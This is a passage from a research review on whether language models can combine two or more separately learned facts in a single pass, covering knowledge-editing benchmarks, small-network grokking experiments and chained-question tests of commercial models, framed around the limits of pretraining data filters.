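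A chain of thought solves this because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as input. When both facts are in the same document, the model can skip Hay altogether. The hypothesis could also explain why the model succeeds with Scala, a difference that Balesni and colleagues leave unexplained. Scala appears thousands of times in pretraining data, sometimes as the thing a sentence leads up to and sometimes as the thing it starts from. The model may have learned to connect the two roles long before it was trained on any facts about Nadia. For Hay, it has only one fact about a spouse and one about a birthplace to learn from.

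The invented names may also have made the task harder, because most of them are ordinary words, such as Hay, Showing and Walking, that already have other meanings for the model. The models did well with a chain of thought, so they can handle such names, but they may not handle them as well when they answer immediately.

### Facts that editing changes

The same difficulty appeared earlier in research on knowledge editing, which alters particular facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If an edit changes a model's answer about who the British prime minister is to Rishi Sunak, its answer about who is married to the prime minister should change too.

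Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, a benchmark of such questions, from chains of two to four facts in Wikidata, a public database. They kept only the chains whose every fact GPT-J could recall, then changed one or more facts in each. In one case, the changes make James Watt the creator of WALL-E, the robot in the Pixar film, and move Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. A model asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, California. Each question came in three wordings, and it counted as correct if the model answered any of them correctly.

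Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of these multi-hop questions. The researchers then applied ROME, which finds a layer involved in recalling a fact and rewrites part of that layer's MLP. The edited model recalled 88% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions, or 19.9% with a chain of thought.

The drop is smaller on RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) present in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It tests six kinds of consequence of an edit, two of which involve composition. Suppose an editor gives the musician Prince a new sibling. In *Compositionality I*, the edited fact is the first hop, as in a question about the profession of Prince's sibling. In *Compositionality II*, it is the second hop, as in a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is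 Prince. After being edited with ROME, a version of GPT-2 answered about 38% of both kinds of question correctly.

Differences between the two benchmarks help explain the gap. MQuAKE's chains have up to four hops and up to four edits, whereas Cohen and colleagues test facts closely connected to a single edit. Their benchmark also counts only edits that the model learned and questions whose original answers it knew.

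An edit usually has to replace an old belief, which can reappear when the model combines facts. Filtering leaves no old belief about the removed conclusion. The part of RippleEdits that uses recent facts is more relevant here because most of those facts were new to the models. On these facts, methods that change a model's parameters scored between 24% and 54% on Compositionality I, depending on the model and the method. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, stating the new fact in the prompt scored 75%, compared with 48% for changing the parameters.

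### Shi's diagnosis

Shi argues that models fail after fine-tuning because of how fine-tuning writes the new fact into them, and that they can still carry out the second hop. This idea is close to Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis about the two roles of the bridge, but Shi tests it with bridges that the model already knows.

In one example, the researcher edits Qwen2.5-7B to treat the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya as a citizen of Latvia, then asks for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answers "Latvia", repeating the word it has just learned. After training with CaKE, an editing method that adds practice questions requiring reasoning, it answers "Russian", which matches her citizenship before the edit. Both answers are what one would expect if the model never came to represent Lipnitskaya's country as Latvia in a form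 it could use to answer the question.

Many MQuAKE questions can't reveal this problem because the edited fact is the last hop, so the answer is the newly taught name. Shi therefore selected 213 questions in which an edited first hop leads to an unedited second hop, so that the model never sees the answer as the object of the new fact.

The second hop reads the bridge within a range of layers that Shi calls a reading window. Earlier injections of the right country had worked only up to about layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, so reading must start by then. To find where it ends, Shi stopped all tokens after the bridge phrase from attending to it from a chosen layer onwards. The model kept 86% of its previously correct answers when the block began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24, so reading is almost complete by layer 24.

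Inside this window, ordinary fine-tuning barely changes what the phrase represents. At layer 24, the state at the end of the phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% afterwards. Shi then patched in the original model's state for the new entity, taken from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Latvia". Accuracy on one form of the 213 questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Patching in the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Nothing else in the model had changed, so it must already have been able to perform the second hop.

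### Training the bridge directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce the right state by itself. It starts with the usual language-modelling loss on sentences that state the new fact. For a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", let **h** be the state of the model in training at the last token, at the layer where reading ends. Let **e** be the state of the original model at the same layer when it reads "Latvia" in the neutral sentence. The added term measures the squared distance between them, relative to the size of **e**:

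read loss = ‖**h** − **e**‖² / ‖**e**‖²

A similar "keep loss" penalises changes to the same description of other people, so that the rest of the world's skaters don't become Latvian too. The whole objective is

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × (read loss + keep loss)

where *w* sets the weight of the new terms and is 3 in the main experiments. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

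With the added terms, the typical distance at layer 24 fell to 0.16, compared with 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.70 before any training. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose well above what the unedited models achieved on the same chains with the true facts, using their own knowledge.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Shi's added terms | Model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 71% | 54% |
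| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 78% | 61% |

These scores are somewhat generous, because an answer counts if the right name appears anywhere in a short output to either of two wordings of the question. Qwen2.5-7B's improvement is still large under a stricter rule that also rejects outputs naming the bridge or the old answer, with scores of 15%, 50% and 35%, in the order of the table.

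The most useful comparison changes only the state that the model has to imitate. Across the three smaller models, accuracy is only 22% to 23% when the target is the numerical direction that makes the model produce the word "Latvia", and 25% to 27% when it is the word's input embedding. A model can be about to output a name without being in the state it reaches after reading that name. Balesni and colleagues used very similar targets in their two extra loss terms, which may partly explain why supervising the bridge failed in their experiment.

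With Shi's method, Llama 3 8B also did better on the test that combines fictional people with real things, scoring 49% compared with 17% after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 67% when the question named the real thing directly, which left only the second hop, so its score on the two-hop questions was about three quarters of its score on the second hop alone.

Models may store even facts from pretraining in a form that is easier to state than to use. Shi took true facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew and trained it on them again with the added terms. On questions whose second hops were not used in this training, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences reduced it to 57%. The training added no new information about the world, so some of the model's earlier failures must have come from how it represented what it knew.

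However, the model already knew all of Shi's bridge entities. The method needs a good internal representation to copy, which pretraining supplied for Latvia but not for Hay. A model that reads "This is about Hay" will probably represent dried grass, and even after it has learned Hay's birthplace, one fact may not be enough to form a representation that other facts can connect to. Shi's results make the mismatch between producing and reading a name a more credible explanation, but they don't explain why models fail completely when both facts are invented.

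### Which experiment resembles a filtered corpus

None of these experiments reproduces the situation an explicit-statement filter would create, in which a model learns both facts in pretraining, from separate documents. Balesni and colleagues' test with two invented facts does put them in separate documents, and it excludes shortcuts even more thoroughly than a filter would. But it teaches both facts through fine-tuning, and the bridge appears only in the fine-tuning data. In the test with Scala, the bridge appears in the pretraining data as usual, but the model still learns one of the two facts through fine-tuning.

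The researchers also tested 19 commercial and open models on real facts, using Biran and colleagues' question set and the same checks for knowledge and guessing. Many models scored zero in most question categories when answering immediately. Both facts came from pretraining, as they would after filtering. But the first and last entities may well have appeared together in training documents, so models might have succeeded by using shortcuts. The failures are easier to interpret, since a model that fails even when shortcuts may be available is unlikely to be good at composing those facts.

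For a developer, the familiarity of the bridge probably matters most. Ida Venn appears in a newsletter, a biographical dictionary and perhaps little else, so the model may represent Venn no better than Hay. The failure with two invented facts might well carry over to this case, especially since each of those facts came in 30 wordings and the newsletter mentions its fact once. In dangerous science, however, the bridge is often a common reagent, a well-studied organism or a standard technique, which is much closer to Scala because it appears in thousands of training documents and in every grammatical role. If the 20% from the Scala experiment carried over here, filtering would not be enough to keep immediate answers below 10%.

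Models can fail to combine two facts even when the entity linking them is familiar, and this failure isn't limited to fine-tuning. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that recall both facts about a person but fail to combine them if that person never appeared in a compositional context during pretraining. A model's ability to deduce a filtered fact may therefore depend on how the text left after filtering uses the relevant people and things, as well as on which facts it states.

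The original two-hop curse is therefore a weak reason to trust an explicit-statement filter. It was found in the condition least favourable to composition, where the bridges were unlike most of those a developer has to worry about. It also applies only to immediate answers, since the same models could usually connect Russ with Showing when they could write Hay's name first.

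## What the training data must contain for composition to work

For most commercial models, outsiders can't check which facts the training text combined and which it only stated separately. Researchers get around this by training networks from scratch on invented facts, so they know everything in the training data. These networks are far smaller than commercial models, and their training text is far less varied. But researchers can use them to test directly what the training data must contain, besides two separate facts, for a network to combine those facts in a single pass.

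### Generalisation long after memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, for 40,000 atomic facts in all. They trained a network on every atomic fact and on a much larger number of two-hop facts, which combine two atomic facts without naming the bridge entity that connects them. A two-hop fact might be "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which leaves out Michelle. They built the two-hop facts from only 95% of the atomic facts, called the *composed facts* here. The network saw the other 5%, the *isolated facts*, only on their own.

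The eight-layer GPT-2-style network memorised the training data in about 14,000 steps. Until then, it never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions about composed facts correctly. The researchers kept training it, and its accuracy on these questions became almost perfect after around 50 times as many steps as memorisation had taken. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. On two-hop questions about isolated facts, however, the network still scored zero after two million steps.

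Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. In one of their settings there were 38,000 composed facts and 7.2 times as many composed examples, which makes 273,600. A network that memorises everything has to store

40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items.

A network that composes needs all the atomic facts in its lower layers, where it takes the first hop, and a second copy in its upper layers of those that serve as second hops. That comes to at most

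40,000 + 38,000 = 78,000 items.

Training slowly moves the network towards composing stored facts, which is more efficient than memorising each answer, and this advantage grows with the number of composed examples per fact. With 18 composed examples per fact, the network answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished memorising the training set. Adding more entities while keeping the ratio of composed examples to facts the same made no such difference.

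This would also explain the zero result. No training example rewards the network for storing an isolated fact in its upper layers, so the fact isn't available there for the second hop.

The failure is specific to chains. When Wang and colleagues trained a network to compare two entities, for instance by age, it also succeeded with isolated facts, because it could look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers. A model may therefore reach a filtered conclusion more easily when it follows from comparing two facts than when it follows from chaining them.

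### Four kinds of two-hop question

Each hop of a question can use either a composed or an isolated fact, which gives four combinations. Wang and colleagues tested only the two in which both facts were of the same kind. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) later introduced the full four-way split, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) adopted it. The letters in the combinations' labels stand for "in-distribution" (composed) and "out-of-distribution" (isolated).

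| Test set | First hop | Second hop | Result in an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | composed | composed | about 100% |
| OI | isolated | composed | over 80%, after longer training |
| IO | composed | isolated | near zero |
| OO | isolated | isolated | near zero |

So a network can start from a fact that it has only ever seen on its own, but it can't finish with one.

Ye and colleagues chose some of the facts used in composed examples and removed every example in which those facts were the second hop, while keeping the examples in which they were the first. The network then consistently failed new questions that needed these facts as second hops, but answered other questions as well as before. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable sooner. This suggests that a network can use a fact as a second hop only if the training data includes composed examples with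 the fact in that position, and that examples with it as the first hop aren't enough.

The success with isolated first hops is less well established. Ye and colleagues observed it when 80% of the atomic facts were composed, but not when 50% or 30% were. In a similar test with invented people, Johnston and colleagues found no generalisation to facts they had kept out of either position. It isn't clear which difference between the experiments explains the different results.

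### What the upper layers learn

Ye and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the order in which a network reads. Suppose the question consists of "Barack", "wife" and "birth year", in that order. Since attention only looks back, the network's state at "wife" is exactly the same as when it answers the simpler question of who Barack's wife is. Whatever it learned from the single fact is available at the start of the two-hop question. (In "the birth year of the wife of Barack" the second relation comes first, so this advantage may be smaller in ordinary English.)

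The second hop gets no such help. When the network learns the single fact that Michelle was born in 1964, its lower layers retrieve the year, and its upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive Michelle and have to retrieve the year, which learning the single fact hasn't trained them to do.

Zhang and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first used a linear formula to predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5 of 8. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, so the upper layers were evidently still computing the answers to those. They then stopped the last three layers from attending to the earlier token that carried the needed entity. This hardly changed accuracy on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero.

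If this explanation is right, training only the upper layers should repair the failure. Zhang and colleagues fed isolated facts into those layers as internal states instead of words, without any new two-hop examples. Accuracy on the IO and OO questions rose substantially.

### Running the same layers twice

A simpler fix is to use the same layers for both hops. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper half of the network the same parameters as the lower half, so the network in effect runs the same layers twice. A fact it can look up on the first pass is then also available on the second. Their best GPT-type network scored 97% on the OI and IO questions and 84% on OO. On sentences made from Wikidata, it scored 79% on IO and 66% on OO. A four-layer looped network scored only about 10% on OO, so depth also mattered.

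Wang and colleagues had found that sharing parameters in this way helped with isolated facts, though slowly. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passes through a block of four layers. With one pass, the network failed completely on questions about isolated facts. With two passes, it learned to answer them in about 7,000 rounds of training on the data, and with four passes, in about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does a comparable amount of computation, often had the right bridge in its internal states but never got the second hop right.

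Looped networks could also follow longer chains than any in their training data if they ran more passes when answering. Too many passes made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

It is uncertain how well this would carry over to new knowledge. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks with shared parameters may not generalise to new facts as expected, even after they have developed a circuit for composing. Llama, Qwen and the other open models in the earlier experiments don't loop their layers. But a developer who moved to a looped design could not assume that a filter sufficient for an ordinary model would still be enough.

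### One hundred thousand invented people

Most of these networks read strings of symbols, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues used English sentences in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and a university. Half of the people, the exposed group, could appear in composed text, while the other half appeared only in ordinary biographies. Each person's friend and enemy came from the same half as that person, so nobody in the unexposed group served as a bridge in composed text.

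The researchers trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the biographies plus one of nine kinds of extra text about the exposed group. Some of this text named the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and some left it out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Other versions presented the same information in structured records. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group.

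| Extra training text | Two-hop accuracy, exposed | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Records that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records of both kinds | 76% | 1% |

Gaps in the model's recall of single facts don't explain the last column. The model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about unexposed people without extra text, and 82% with the mixture in the last row. Even when it answered both single-fact questions correctly, it got none of the corresponding two-hop questions right for the unexposed group, compared with 60% for the exposed group.

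The 76% is weaker evidence of composition than it looks. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but their setup doesn't appear to keep the answers out of pretraining, where a sentence like "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" would answer a two-hop question directly. The model also seems to have often answered without first identifying the friend or enemy. It could name that person only 60% of the time, and it did worse on questions where it knew both facts (60%) than on all questions together (76%). A model that first identified the friend should do better when it knows who the friend is. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the tested model learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to compose facts.

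The unexposed group is therefore more informative about filtering. If Marcus's friend's birthplace were the dangerous conclusion, an explicit-statement filter would delete the sentence about Ashford and keep the two biographies. For this question, Marcus would then be much like an unexposed person, whose friend's birthplace the model can't work out. The comparison isn't exact, because the filter would keep other composed sentences about Delia Crane, such as one saying that her cousin's enemy was born in Ashford. The experiment doesn't show whether such sentences would help, since the unexposed group had none, but the OI results suggest they might.

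The experiment also has narrower limits. The largest model had 774 million parameters, and the researchers tested it only without the extra text. A Llama-type network the size of GPT-2 Small gave the same pattern. All the bridges were friends or enemies, and all the text was invented. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, in which related facts often occur together, could replace composed examples.

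### Two copies of each fact

If the second hop needs its own copy of a fact, a network that composes should use about twice as much of its capacity. Johnston and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, used this reasoning to infer that networks of 250,000 to 15 million parameters learn each fact twice.

Their reasoning can be illustrated with 1,000 people who each have 17 relations to other people, such as "boss" or "mother". Picking out one person among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Leaving aside names and other attributes, a network could answer every two-hop question in one of three ways:

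- store each fact once and use it for both hops: 1,000 × 17 × 10 = 170,000 bits
- store each fact twice, once for each hop: 340,000 bits
- memorise the answer to every two-hop question: 1,000 × 17² × 10 = 2,890,000 bits

Earlier work had found that a fully trained network holds about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the three methods would need about 85,000, 170,000 and 1.4 million parameters.

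For immediate answers, the second method fitted the measured capacity best. The fit is rough, because networks trained only on single facts held about 1.6 bits per parameter, not 2. Johnston and colleagues don't regard it as conclusive, but it agrees with what Wang and colleagues had found by looking inside a network.

Some small networks never learned to compose facts. When each person had only four relations, these networks first memorised two-hop answers, which lowered training loss fastest. This used up their capacity before they had learned the single facts, and they remained stuck even though composing would have worked better.

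A large commercial model has plenty of room to store second copies of facts. Whether it stores a second copy of a particular fact probably depends more on how often its training text uses that fact as a second hop than on the model's capacity.

### Longer chains

A filtered conclusion may follow from three or four harmless facts, not just two. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how many composed examples a small GPT-2 network needs as the chain of facts gets longer. The larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations, and questions could start from 100 of the people. That gives 100 × 20² = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, and each further hop multiplies the number by 20.

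| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

"Worked" here means more than 80% accuracy on new questions. The researchers tested only certain sizes, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower. But half the listed amount gave 5% accuracy on three-hop questions and 6% on four-hop questions.

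The network needs so much data mainly because there are so many combinations of relations, and less because of the number of facts in the chain. When the first two relations were the same in every four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough again. Teaching the network short chains before long ones reduced the requirement to 40,000 examples for three hops and 100,000 for four, but the number still grew with every hop.

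Longer chains also take up more layers. In the four-hop network, replacing the first bridge affected the answer mainly in layer 1, and replacing the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, with later bridges further up. Yao and colleagues add a proof that the number of layers *L* must in the worst case grow linearly with the number of hops *k*, provided that attention doesn't depend on which entity the question is about:

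*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

Here *p* is the number of bits per number in the network, *d* is the length of the hidden state and *H* is the number of attention heads per layer. For a network like theirs, with *d* = 768, *H* = 12 and, say, *p* = 16, the denominator is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12, or about 1.2 million. The formula therefore wouldn't require a second layer until the chain had more than a million hops. For chains of realistic length, the evidence that depth matters comes from the layer-by-layer lookups, not the proof.

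If these results carry over to large models, a model that answers immediately is much less likely to deduce a conclusion that requires combining four facts than one that requires two. This protection largely disappears when the model can write out its reasoning first.

### Does ordinary text provide the practice?

Llama 3 8B could still sometimes combine an invented fact about Nadia's favourite language with a natural fact about Scala, which may seem odd given all this. Possibly the fact about Scala had already appeared as a second hop in ordinary text. For example, someone writing about Apache Spark, a data-processing program written mainly in Scala, might mention, without naming Scala, that Martin Odersky created its main programming language. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies counted such sentences in Llama's training data.

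This fits the main results of Balesni and colleagues. The questions about Nadia would belong to the OI set, because their first hop is isolated and their second is practised. The questions about Russ and Hay would belong to the OO set, because the worked two-hop examples in training all concerned other triplets. The small networks succeed on OI questions and fail on OO questions, as Llama did.

But a model can sometimes use a fact as a second hop even if that fact never appeared in a composed training example. In Feng and colleagues' ranking test, OLMo 7B could do this with a newly taught fact, such as John Doe being the mayor of Tokyo, where a small network would have failed. Long and varied pretraining may have taught the model to store new facts where either hop can use them, at least when they concern something as familiar as Tokyo.

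That makes it hard to tell whether Llama succeeded with Scala because its training text had used that particular fact as a second hop or because it had a good representation of Scala in general. Well-known things usually meet both conditions. Researchers could test this with an open model whose training data is public. They would choose facts that are stated equally often in the data and are about equally familiar things, but only some of which are also used there as second hops. If seeing a fact used as a second hop matters, the model should compose those facts more often than the others.

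Some independent evidence suggests that facts a model can recall differ in how useful they are. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes *active* facts, which support generalisation beyond their own recall, from *inert* ones, which don't. In one of its tests, a model learns to answer "crab" for Paris and is then tested on whether it gives the same answer for Munich. How a model represented the relevant facts before fine-tuning predicted success better than how well it recalled them, even after controlling for how often their subjects appear in pretraining text. These results are another reason not to treat recall as proof that a model can use a fact, although they don't concern two-hop reasoning.

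Ordinary text may also provide much less practice than the small networks had. Zhang and colleagues estimate from Wang and colleagues' results that grokking requires at least about 5.4 composed examples per atomic fact. They report that the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, offer only about 0.5. To get enough examples for their own test with real facts, they had to select the part of Wikidata around 100 unusually well-connected people. Practice in composition is therefore probably concentrated on well-known people and things.

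### Which premise of the Harrow example could a model use?

To answer immediately, a model would have to use Fact 1 (the archive is in Ida Venn's only building) for the first hop and Fact 2 (Venn designed the Telby Corn Exchange) for the second.

The main risk with Fact 1 is that the model never learns it, because only one newsletter mentions it. If the model does learn it, the OI results suggest that it could use Fact 1 as a first hop even though no text has combined that fact with anything else. Johnston and colleagues' results suggest that it could not.

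Fact 2 has the opposite problem. The biographical dictionary, and perhaps a few guidebooks, teach the model to answer "the Telby Corn Exchange" when someone asks what Venn designed, but it may still fail to find the building when Venn's name is only an intermediate result. A small network would need another text that uses Fact 2 as a second hop, such as a memoir which mentions that the mayor's daughter designed the Corn Exchange without naming her. An explicit-statement filter would keep the memoir because it doesn't mention the archive. The model's ability to deduce the archive's location may thus depend on a document that seems irrelevant. Checking only whether both premises survive the filter would miss this dependence.

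The model might also recover the location without either premise. Ye and colleagues removed some single facts from the training data but kept composed examples that relied on them, and the network could still name the missing entity. In the Harrow case, the filter might delete every statement that the archive is in the Corn Exchange but leave sentences that describe the archive's building as having opened in 1871 and having a green clock tower. If other texts describe the Corn Exchange the same way, the model could match the descriptions to infer the archive's location.

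Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with comparisons. They withheld a tenth of the values in their dataset, such as some people's ages, but left in sentences about who was older or younger than whom. The network inferred most of the missing values and correctly answered 99.3% of test questions comparing people whose values had been withheld. The training data contained about 50 comparisons for each missing value. That is probably far more than a local newsletter would contain about one building, but perhaps no more than the scientific literature contains about a well-studied organism.

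## Whether newer and larger models compose more

Experiments on small networks show what composition requires, but not how often commercial models meet those requirements. A filter that works for one generation of models may fail for the next. To find out whether composition is improving, researchers have to ask finished models about real facts, and their correct answers can be hard to interpret.

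### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Besides using the shortcut from documents that mention both Johansson and the United States, a model could guess the United States because it is a common answer to questions about countries, or rely on the simpler fact that Johansson was born there.

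Yang and colleagues built their test set, SOCRATES, to exclude such cases. They dropped questions whose first and last entities have a well-known direct relation, and questions where a name reveals the bridge (for example, "University of Washington" reveals the United States). The check for entities that occur in the same document then cut about 100,000 candidates to 7,232. The researchers also built a second set with nearly the same mix of question types but none of these precautions, and scored it without excluding guesses. Average composability was about three times as high on the second set.

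A 2024 study tested 41 models and found that the results depended heavily on the type of bridge, the entity that links the two facts. When the bridge was a country, latent composability was 84.5% for GPT-4o and 82.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it was a year, the figures were 5.7% and 6.7%. The country result persisted when the researchers used Google Search to extend their co-occurrence check to the whole web. They suspect that models do better with countries because they have more often read country facts together or in composed form, which would fit the role of exposure in small networks.

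GPT-4o's overall score of 7.6% mostly reflects how it did on questions where the bridge is a year. These make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, or 96%, while the bridge is a country in only 166. With equal numbers of the two types and the same success rate on each, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. A single percentage therefore can't describe how well a model composes facts, and a trend across models is informative only if the questions stay the same.

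### Chains that run through numbers

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked old and new models the same set of chained questions. Each chain begins with a question whose answer is a whole number, N, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The next hop uses N to pick out something else, such as the element with atomic number N, the Nth state to join the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 + N.

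One two-hop question is "Which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A third hop might be to find a state's motto or the day of the month on which a prizewinner was born. Since that day is also a number, it can lead to a fourth hop.

To avoid shortcuts, Greenblatt used unusual combinations, such as Tesla and radon, that few documents are likely to connect. Each template has enough possible answers that a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so familiar that it works almost like a name for Andrew Johnson and would let the model skip a hop.

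| Model | Released | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 60% | 34% |

The improvement is large, and it occurred on questions with numbers as bridges, which are much more like the years GPT-4o failed on than the countries it did well on. But these scores are percentages of all questions, so they also depend on how many of the single facts a model can recall. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is much better at recalling obscure prizewinners. If so, much of the gap in the table reflects differences in recall rather than in the ability to compose facts.

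### Where the chain breaks

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. It's worth checking whether this is just what the shorter chains would lead one to expect. For Gemini 3 Pro, the third hop reduced accuracy from 60% to 34%, so it kept 0.34 / 0.60 ≈ 57% of its successes. If a fourth hop cost the same share, the score would be

0.34 × 0.57 ≈ 19%

Lucky guesses hardly affect this. If 4% of questions were guessable, the same calculation would predict about 20%. The actual score was far lower, so a constant loss per hop doesn't describe what happened. (Opus 4 can't help here, since its predicted score of 1.6% is itself below what guessing might achieve.)

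The model may have run out of layers in which to look up another fact. Alternatively, the longer chains may contain harder facts, because many of them include the number of counties in a state or the exact day someone was born. Another of Greenblatt's tests suggests that the model can often follow four links when it doesn't have to retrieve each fact from its parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones when the prompt contained a table of the possible facts for each hop and repeated the tables and the question.

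Retrieving several facts is also much easier when none depends on another. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0% when they had to recall two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, and add them. Their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0% when they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. The large difference between the models therefore appeared only when they had to use the result for another lookup. A developer who tests only whether a model can combine facts in parallel could badly overestimate how well it follows chains, or miss an improvement in chaining.

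### Counting to 300

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table come from prompts that counted from 1 to 300 after each question. These *filler tokens* contain no information about the answer, yet they raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. Opus 4's score rose from 17% to 31% on two hops and from 5% to 7% on three. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

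Filler gives the network more tokens at which to process the question, but no more layers. The state at each token can draw on the question and on the filler before it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined how two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use these extra tokens. In one task, the model has to give the last letter of the name of an Indian state's capital, which requires identifying the city first. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. It helped only when it came between the question and the answer. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences did worse.

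Attention from the answer's position shifted from the question to the filler tokens, which themselves attended to the question. When DeepSeek had to add two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed the first number mostly at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

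To test whether the model used what was stored at the filler tokens, the researchers copied the attention data at those tokens from one question into another. With a hundred dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This is good evidence that filler carries part of the computation. However, Brauer and colleagues found that the pattern looked more like the usual single-pass computation spread over more tokens than like a hidden chain of thought.

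Anyone who tests a filter against immediate answers should include filler in some prompts, because users can easily add it and it nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop score.

The Gemini scores are also less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for the model, included twenty worked examples to discourage reasoning, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to different companies' models, so there is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter did not return the text. Two results make this less likely as a general explanation, because a model already reasoning in words would gain little from 300 numbers and should have answered more than a handful of the four-hop questions.

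### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. Subramani instructed the models to answer immediately and ran each prompt at least 20 times per model, collecting 540 answers from each model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

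The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. The shortest requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description, so the model must first work out which city is meant.

| How the question describes Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
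|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The two middle rows are based on 50 answers per model, too few to distinguish 70% from 62% with confidence. But the last step reduced Astra's score by two thirds, even though Einstein's birthplace is well known. The length of the chain therefore seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the facts.

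Subramani wrote the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model might still guess the right name without working out that the capital is Belgrade. But that shortcut would work equally well in all four versions, and Astra's scores fell steeply across them. It is more plausible that Astra resolves most of the chain, at least some of the time. A version without the river would help to settle this.

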